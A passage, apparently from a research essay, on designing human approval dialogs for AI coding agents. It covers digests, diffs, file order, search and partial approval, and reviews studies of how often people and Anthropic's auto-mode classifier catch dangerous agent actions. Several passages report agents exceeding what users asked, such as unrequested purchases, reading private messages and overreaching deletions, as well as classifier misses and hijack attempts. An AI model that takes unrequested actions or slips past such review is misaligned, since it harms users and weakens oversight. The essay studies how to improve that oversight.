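These conditions were favourable because participants knew their job was to compare codes, and one scored comparison in ten was an attack. In a pilot, people who encountered attacks more often detected more of them, so somebody who almost never sees a mismatch would probably do worse. Dechand and colleagues did not test whether people would compare fingerprints without being asked, and earlier work they cite suggests people rarely do.

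A second experiment found a much wider range of attack success rates. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017; abstract on CPS-VO), 661 people compared fingerprints in eight formats under different configurations. The simulated attack succeeded 6% of the time in the best configuration and 72% in the worst. Having people select the matching fingerprint from several performed poorly, so asking approvers to pick the right digest from a list will probably do little to make them attentive.

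### When to show a digest

A developer who sees only one dialog has nothing to compare the digest with, so displaying it may only make the dialog look secure. Dechand and colleagues report that participants considered exotic-looking codes more secure, although every format gave the same protection.

A digest is useful when there is a second copy of the request. The developer can search the log for the digest to find what they approved last month, or check that a phone and a laptop show the same request. If a colleague also has to approve the deletion, the two can read out the first few characters to make sure they are discussing the same version.

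In these cases the usual problem is an outdated copy, not an attacker. The digests of two versions of a request differ throughout, which is much easier to see than a small difference in the middle. Some people will still make mistakes. Dechand and colleagues excluded 46 of their 1,047 participants for incorrectly answering control questions in which the codes were obviously different.

Eight hexadecimal characters are enough to tell versions apart, because two versions would share them by accident only about once in 4.3 billion times. But an attacker could keep altering irrelevant details of a request until its first eight characters matched, which would take a little over an hour on average at a million attempts a second. The host application must therefore compare the whole digest. If two devices can exchange data, software should also compare the whole digest between them and display the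 result in words, such as "Same request as on your laptop".

### What the Bybit signers saw and signed

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, call it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. At least three people gave the approval that the wallet required.

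*How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports that the signers believed they were authorizing a routine transaction, but they actually approved a replacement of the code that controlled the wallet, which gave the attackers control. It adds that the signers' hardware wallets, small devices that hold a signing key and have their own display, did not show the full meaning of what people were signing.

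CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays the account of Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last. Zhou said the web page showed the correct address and transaction data, and that he did not check the data on the hardware wallet before signing. It is unclear whether checking would have stopped him, because he might not have been able to interpret the data.

A signature, like an approval tied to a digest, covers exact content. Recomputing a digest before the transaction ran would have found no mismatch, because the signers had signed the transaction that ran. The error was that the screen showed them something different from what they signed. An approval dialog should therefore build its summary and diff from the same text it hashes. Adding approvers is a weak safeguard if they all rely on the same false display.

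One response is to make the signing device itself show a readable description. ERC-7730, a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain that predates the theft, defines a file that specifies how wallets should present a program's operations. A device could then show "Replace the code that controls this wallet" instead of encoded data. This approach depends on somebody writing an accurate description for each operation, just as a canonical summary depends on good rules.

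For the test-accounts request, a phone used as a second screen should receive the full text of the action and produce its own summary. If it only shows the laptop's summary, it will repeat any errors in it.

### Diff views and what they leave out

A diff view lets the developer read the changes themselves. It normally marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. One of the 37 file edits might look like this:

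```
-    "m.testa@mail.example",
```

A diff line showing that an entry was removed from a list is accurate but nearly useless to a developer who can't see the list's name, which may be 40 lines further up. Removing an entry from "test_logins" does little harm to anyone who isn't a tester, but if the list is "paid_accounts", a paying customer may lose access.

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) identifies two problems with agents that run in a terminal. Context is missing, and a large change appears as one long stream of additions and deletions. The tool moves the review to a web page, where the user sees the proposed command with an explanation, the affected files and a diff, and can expand any file to read the change in place.

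This design is sensible, but little evidence supports it. Zhuang and colleagues demonstrate AgentClick on a plan and on emails but not on a code change, and they ran no user study. Agents connect to AgentClick by following written instructions to submit a proposal and wait. This makes the system easy to add, but an agent that ignored the instructions could act without review, so the host application still has to hold the tool call until a person approves it.

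Tools often shorten a long diff by folding very large or software-generated files down to their names. Folding a generated file usually saves time, since few people read thousands of lines that a program can produce again. But it can also hide an unwanted change, so the summary has to report anything unusual in the folded parts.

### The order of the files

Reviewers look less at the file that comes last. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 34 of 56 developers (61%) found the discount error when its file came first, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. On average, developers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, though they may not have been reading the whole time.

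Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 proposed code changes from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Files nearer the top received more comments, though the relationship was fairly weak. It held even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test.

Reviewers may recognize that position affects reviews in general but not notice the effect in their own work. After the experiment, 72.6% of participants thought position had not influenced whether they found the discount error. In a separate survey of 1,355 developers, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 63.9% were concerned that the default order could make them miss bugs.

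The host application should choose the order in which a diff shows edits, and not rely on approvers to compensate for a poor one. Most review tools sort files alphabetically, which puts a dangerous edit at the bottom if the file's name starts with a "z". Fixed rules could instead put permanent deletions first, then edits to files that control who can log in, then everything else. The agent should not choose the order, because it could put the edit that most needs attention last.

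Rahman and colleagues also suggest showing which files a reviewer has covered. A label such as "19 of 37 files opened" would help a developer who returns after an interruption. It should not count as proof of a careful review, since people can open a file without reading it. In the projects Rahman and colleagues studied, even files that drew more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later.

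### Searching the whole change

With search, the developer can go straight to a particular risk without reading the change from top to bottom.

| Search or filter | What it finds in the test-accounts request |
|---|---|
| Removed lines only | Everything the edits delete from the 37 files |
| "customers" | Every mention of the table, including in scripts that run later |
| Addresses outside the company's test domain | Accounts that may belong to real people |

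If the company gives its genuine test accounts addresses at its own domain, the last filter reduces the 1,204 rows to the four customers. Excluding the rows the developer expects is more useful here than searching for a name, because the developer has no reason to search for "Testa".

The search has to include folded parts. A browser's built-in search finds only text that the page has loaded, so if a folded file loads only when somebody opens it, a search for "customers" can return nothing even though the file mentions that table. A false "No results" is worse than having no search box, because the developer may take it as evidence that the change is safe. The dialog should report something like "3 matches, 2 in folded files", open the file when the developer selects a match, and list any file it could not search.

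Search needs looser rules for comparing text than the digest does. A letter such as "é" can be stored either as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and both look the same on screen. RFC 8785 requires programs to leave such text as it is, so the two versions produce different digests, but a search for "José" should find both.

Search helps only with risks the approver thinks to look for, so it cannot replace a summary on the card that lists the four accounts that have orders. No published experiment appears to have measured whether search helps approvers catch unsafe requests.

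### Keeping all three on one screen

| Part of the dialog | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | What will this do, and to how much? | Whether a particular line is wrong |
| Digest | Is this the request I saw elsewhere? | What the request does |
| Diff | What exactly changes? | What the changes add up to |

If these parts are on separate tabs, the developer has to remember one while reading another. A developer who finds a suspicious line in the twentieth file needs to see whether the summary lists that file as recoverable, and must be able to refuse without scrolling back through 19 files.

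The summary and the buttons should stay fixed while the diff scrolls in its own area. A short digest fits on the same line as the request's title. The host application should create the summary, digest and diff from the same version and replace them together, or the developer could read an old diff under a new summary.

Fixed buttons let people approve a diff without scrolling. A designer could put "Approve" at the end of the diff instead, but most people would learn to jump to the bottom without reading.

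On a phone, or when a user with poor eyesight enlarges the text, the fixed parts may leave no room for the diff. The summary can then shrink to its most serious line, with "Reject" still beside it. If only one button fits, it should be "Reject", as in Joshi's notifications for locked phones.

### Approving part of a request

A developer who has found the four customers may want to delete the other 1,200 rows now. AgentClick lets users approve individual hunks (separate blocks of changed lines in a diff) and ask the agent to rewrite the rest.

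Removing anything from a request creates a new action. The old digest covers 1,204 rows, so it cannot authorize deleting 1,200. The host application has to build the smaller action, summarize it and compute a new digest before it accepts an approval. This need not add a step for the developer, because the card can update as they remove rows. Once it shows "Delete 1,200 rows" with no orders among them, one press approves the version on screen. The button should stay inactive while the summary is updating.

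The host application should remove the rows itself. If the agent writes a new command instead, it could also change something else. In that case, a diff between the old and new requests could show the developer that only the four rows were removed, so they wouldn't have to review the whole request again.

Unlike database rows, which are often independent, file edits often depend on one another. Suppose one edit deletes a function and another deletes the line that uses it. If the developer accepts the first and rejects the second, the program may crash, although accepting both or neither would be safe. The 37 files alone allow about 137 billion combinations, and the agent has probably tested only the complete set. The host application can group dependent edits, or run the project's automated tests on the chosen combination before it enables "Approve".

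Deciding which files should start out ticked is harder. If all 37 do, a file the developer never opened counts as approved. If none do, approving everything takes 37 presses, which is tedious when the request is harmless. A fair compromise is to start with none ticked and offer a "Select all" button for edits that the company can undo. The button should not select permanent deletions, so the developer has to select them separately.

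## How often people refuse, and how much the interface changes it

People who use agents rarely refuse permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

Anthropic published the 97% figure on 7 August 2026 to justify a product change. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier, a language model that judges actions, replaces most approval prompts. The company therefore had an interest in showing that people review badly, and its post gives only summary figures.

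### Why an approval rate proves little

Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click through reflexively. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show this, because the rate depends on how many requests are harmless.

The refusals are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 5 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and each of the three approvers in this table refuses 30 prompts. All three then have an approval rate of 97%.

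| Approver | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Dangerous prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes every danger | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Recognizes 13.6% of dangers | 0.7 | 29.3 | 4.3 |
| Refuses at random | 0.15 | 29.85 | 4.85 |

The legitimate approval rate is also nearly the same in every row, at 97.0% to 97.5%, but the unsafe approval rate ranges from 0% to 97%. The middle row's unsafe approval rate of 13.6% comes from an experiment by Anthropic.

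### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

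Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other two cells of this table follow from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every tester had also reviewed the commands the classifier let through, the share of commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers would have caught few of the commands the classifier missed.

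They also did worse in longer sessions, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain this, but testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have been less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random.

The testers had none of their own code at risk, so a developer working on a customer database might pay more attention. But that developer might still miss the mistake in the test-accounts request, which is harder to spot than the clearly dangerous planted commands. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts or how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, so the comparison covers only how often each let a dangerous command through.

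The experiment compared people with a classifier, not one dialog design with another. Testers could have done better or worse with a canonical summary, a different button layout or a warning specific to the command.

### The case for automatic review

The argument for replacing most approval dialogs has four premises:

1. People approve most of the dangerous requests they see.
2. They do so mainly because there are too many prompts, which a better dialog would not change.
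3. Frequent prompts lead people to switch review off altogether.
4. Software catches more dangerous actions and interrupts less.

If all four are true, software should review most actions, and people should see only the few that remain.

Testers in the tester study approved 86.4% of the planted commands, which supports the claim that people approve dangerous requests, at least with the dialog it used. But the rate varies a great deal. It was well below 86.4% for every interface in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where people knew that judging requests was their only job.

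Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue from earlier prompts can account for only a small part of the failures. The rest could come from the wording of the prompt, the artificial setting or habits the testers brought with them. A better dialog might reduce the failures caused by wording, but nobody has tested whether it would.

The evidence that people switch review off is much stronger. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can put almost any action into a Python script. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62%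 had used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

Some of the 62% may have granted permission for only one narrow command, but a dialog can't protect a user who never sees it. Zhong and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their reports of damaged files, but they blame uninformative prompts as well as excessive ones. If they are right, better prompts could also keep some people from switching review off.

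The 89% is the best evidence that software reviews better than people do. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own modes, so people who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work, and because a language model graded the harm.

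In a third result, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's review prevents hijacking, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without any review, which means the models themselves resisted nearly every attack.

### What the classifier would make of the test accounts

In Anthropic's earlier description, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Leaving these out stops the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. For the test-accounts request, the classifier would receive "remove the test accounts" and a command that deletes every row whose email address contains "test", but not the list with the four customers on it. It might still block the command for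 permanently deleting production data, but it could also classify the command as what the developer asked for.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorized the action. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, a rough calculation gives a range of 9% to 30% for the true rate. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. Anthropic acknowledges in the same post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that users check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

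Auto mode also keeps the dialog. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Some categories, such as sending secrets to an outside service, are meant to stay blocked whatever the user says.

The design of the remaining dialogs then matters more. If 5 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, a classifier that blocks 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the rest will block about 4.5 dangerous actions and 4 harmless ones. If the host application asks a person about each blocked action, the person sees 8 or 9 prompts instead of 1,000.

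| Who reviews | Dangerous actions that run, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| People alone, as in the tester study | 4.3 |
| Classifier alone, with no appeal to a person | 0.6 |
| Classifier, then people who approve as often as the testers did | 4.4 |
| Classifier, then people who approve as often as volunteers did with the Cumulative Consent Ledger (24.2%) | 1.6 |

These figures are only illustrative because they combine studies with different tasks and participants. They show that careless approval can cancel nearly all of the classifier's benefit. The proportion of prompts that involve dangerous actions also depends on how rare those actions are. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, about 98% of the blocks will be false alarms, and approvers may learn to override the blocks.

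### Whether people refuse more when prompts are rarer

Defenders of approval dialogs reply that people would refuse more often if requests were rarer and better designed. They can cite Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts.

This shows that Claude Code's users don't simply approve whatever is on the screen. But a plan is a different kind of question, and a user can reject one over taste. The developer might turn down a plan to delete the test accounts because they would rather archive them. That feedback is useful, but it doesn't show that the developer would notice four customers in a list of rows. Many plans may also deserve rejection. Nobody has sorted them into good and bad ones, so the 39% has the same weakness as the 97%.

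In a fair test, people would see the same permission question at different frequencies. The closest published comparison is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, for which Ting Yan studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and payments. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

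One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had sorted the actions in advance into 8 that ran automatically and 10 that the participant decided on. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Automatic review | Participant's own rules |
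|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved at a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The automatic reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, so people in the first two groups answered the same seven requests. Those who saw them among 10 prompts approved slightly more of them than those who saw them among 18. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people refuse more often when prompts are rarer. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result may not hold for a hundred.

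### Rules that send the decision back

Participants who wrote their own rules let through the most unrequested actions. They blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), in an analysis that adjusted for the action and its order. They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the group with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

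Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 more unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

These participants saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", so the requests they answered differed from those in the other groups. That explains only part of the gap, because they would still have approved 58% if each automatic block under a "never" rule had counted as a refusal. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already made the important decisions, but Yan's data can't show why they approved more.

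Participants' stated preferences were a poor guide to their later answers. Before the task, they said which actions an assistant should never take. They later received prompts for 56 unrequested actions they had ruled out, and approved 24 of them. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so satisfaction scores would not have revealed the weaker protection.

The study was a short simulation with nothing at stake. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among the 94 people recruited before then. For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" rules would have blocked two unrequested actions without interfering with any necessary one. A settings page could warn people what "ask" means with a line such as "The agent will ask you each time, and the action will run if you say yes".

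### Permissions with a narrower scope

Yan suggests letting people approve something narrower than a whole category, such as messages to one recipient. Li, Khabra and colleagues built and tested such a system, ConLeash, in *Options, Not Clicks* (May 2026). It sits between the host application and the servers that provide tools. When an agent wants to search a folder, ConLeash offers choices such as "this folder" or "the parent folder". It then prompts the user again only when a search falls outside the chosen limit.

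Sixteen people compared ConLeash with ordinary buttons for "allow", "deny" and "always allow". Each completed three tasks with each interface, and the researchers balanced the order. Lasting permissions made up 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash's were safer because each covered a specific place or recipient instead of everything a tool could do. ConLeash also let 41.9% of tool calls run under a permission the participant had already given. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

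These results show that people will use narrower permissions when a dialog offers them. But the results are counts of permissions and preferences, and don't include how often participants approved unsafe requests. A participant who set ten sensible limits could still have approved a harmful request to exceed one of them. Sixteen volunteers are also too few to measure anything but a large effect.

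In a separate test, Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. By their definition, the agent exceeded an earlier permission 291 times. ConLeash detected 278 of these, Claude Code's auto mode stopped 6, and a standing grant for a whole tool would have stopped none.

The 6 of 291 is compatible with Anthropic's 89%, because crossing a limit isn't necessarily dangerous. Deleting a folder in a second project may be what the developer wants. Auto mode checks for actions that are risky in themselves, and Li and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary. Their own approach adds a delay, because a language model has to describe each call before it can be checked against the rules. This took 4.69 seconds per call in their tests, although they expect stored results to remove most of the delay.

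### What practitioners say they do

Software practitioners report reviewing requests more carefully than the tester study found. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

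The answers also suggest that people check some requests more carefully than others. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to let an agent read than do other things. If people behave this way, a high approval rate for harmless reads is weak evidence of how they treat deletions, and a single average for all prompts hides the difference.

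Only 3 of the 16 participants in the ConLeash study said they read prompts carefully, and even that count may be too high, because people tend to overestimate their own care. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, which probably attracted people with strong views about permissions. One participant said they skip prompts because having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

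### What repetition does to attention

Researchers studied habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt as it is repeated, long before coding agents existed. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an early brain-imaging experiment in which people's response to a security warning was weaker the second time they saw it and kept weakening with each repetition.

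In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded participants' brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week as the same warnings appeared repeatedly. Attention fell during each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week. It fell less when the warning's appearance changed, for example when it had an added symbol, turned red, or moved as it opened.

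For three weeks, the researchers also observed how people responded to permission warnings while installing apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance varied. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that varying the appearance increased attention and compliance by 20%.

Changing the look of an approval dialog is therefore worth testing, within limits. Moving the buttons around could make people press the wrong one, and if every tenth harmless edit had a red background, approvers would learn to ignore red. A different appearance is better reserved for requests that differ in substance, such as permanent deletions. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments that also support this. People who got used to ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings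 too, and a different look or way of responding reduced this effect. An agent's "task finished" messages should therefore look different from its requests to delete data.

Habituation can make people miss changes in a familiar dialog. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which people answered the same message many times in quick succession. When the message changed, only 14% noticed immediately. For the same reason, a developer who has approved thirty edits could miss a deletion request shown in the same layout.

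A 2019 replication of a study on habituation to security warnings did not reproduce the original result, according to *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026). The replication added a payment for participants and used a different statistical test, so it doesn't show that the original was wrong. But it suggests that the size of the effect depends on what people stand to gain by paying attention.

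### Browser warnings that people heeded

Field data from web browsers suggest that people heed at least some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed in ordinary use, and measured how often people continued to the website anyway.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
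| Phishing (a site that imitates another to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified website certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Almost all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while certificate warnings often appeared because a harmless website was misconfigured. People may have learned which warnings to believe. If so, an agent that asks only when there is a real problem should get more refusals, which is a better argument for fewer prompts than the figure on plans. But approvers give up more by refusing than browser users do by turning back.

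The 37-point gap between the two certificate warnings suggests that design matters, but Akhawe and Felt are cautious about the cause. Chrome did not let people continue at all on some important websites, which could account for up to 15 of those points. Firefox also saved exceptions, so it warned people only once about a site they chose to visit repeatedly. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited a second one nine times would count as continuing 50% of the time in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

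Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome one, but the researchers doubt that the extra clicks explain much of the difference in how often people continued. Of the people who made the first two clicks in Firefox, 84% also made the third. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required more clicks than Firefox, yet Chrome users still continued more often. Extra steps before "Approve" may therefore have little effect if they give the approver nothing new to consider.

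### How to measure a dialog

A company that wants to know whether its approval dialog works needs both the unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate. To estimate them, it can have people judge which past requests in a sample were dangerous, without seeing how the approver answered. But dangerous requests are rare. Estimating an unsafe approval rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 dangerous requests if the true rate is near 50%. If 1 request in 200 is dangerous, finding that many would mean judging about 77,000 requests.

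Planted test requests avoid this problem. The host application shows a request that it will never carry out, as in Anthropic's experiment, and records the answer. Some test requests should be obviously dangerous, and others should resemble the test-accounts request, with one bad detail in a reasonable task. Others should look alarming but be harmless, to catch needless refusals. Approvers should know that tests occur but not when, and the application should tell them right after each one, so that nobody believes a real deletion has run.

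To compare two dialogs, the company should assign people to them at random and give both groups the same requests. Detecting a fall in unsafe approvals from 50% to 40% takes roughly 385 unsafe requests per dialog if each person answers one. If each person answers several, the test needs more requests, because one careless person's answers are likely to be similar.

The results should keep rejections, dismissals and unanswered requests apart. Here is an invented example with 200 planted requests of each kind:

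| Outcome | Unsafe requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 170 |
| Rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Dismissed | 40 | 12 |
| No response | 20 | 8 |

The unsafe approval rate is 30%, and the legitimate approval rate is 85%. But the 40 dismissed unsafe requests are still undecided, and the host application may show them again. If people approve half of them the second time, the unsafe approval rate rises to 40%. The company should also count dangerous actions that ran under a standing grant, since a dialog can appear to improve only because people have stopped seeing it.

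Finally, the company should report both rates by position in the session, for example for the first 10 prompts, prompts 11 to 50, and later prompts. People may answer a dialog well at first but badly by their sixtieth prompt, and an average over the whole session would hide that. The company should also place the planted requests at random and compare the same people early and late, so that a difference between careful and careless users isn't mistaken for fatigue.
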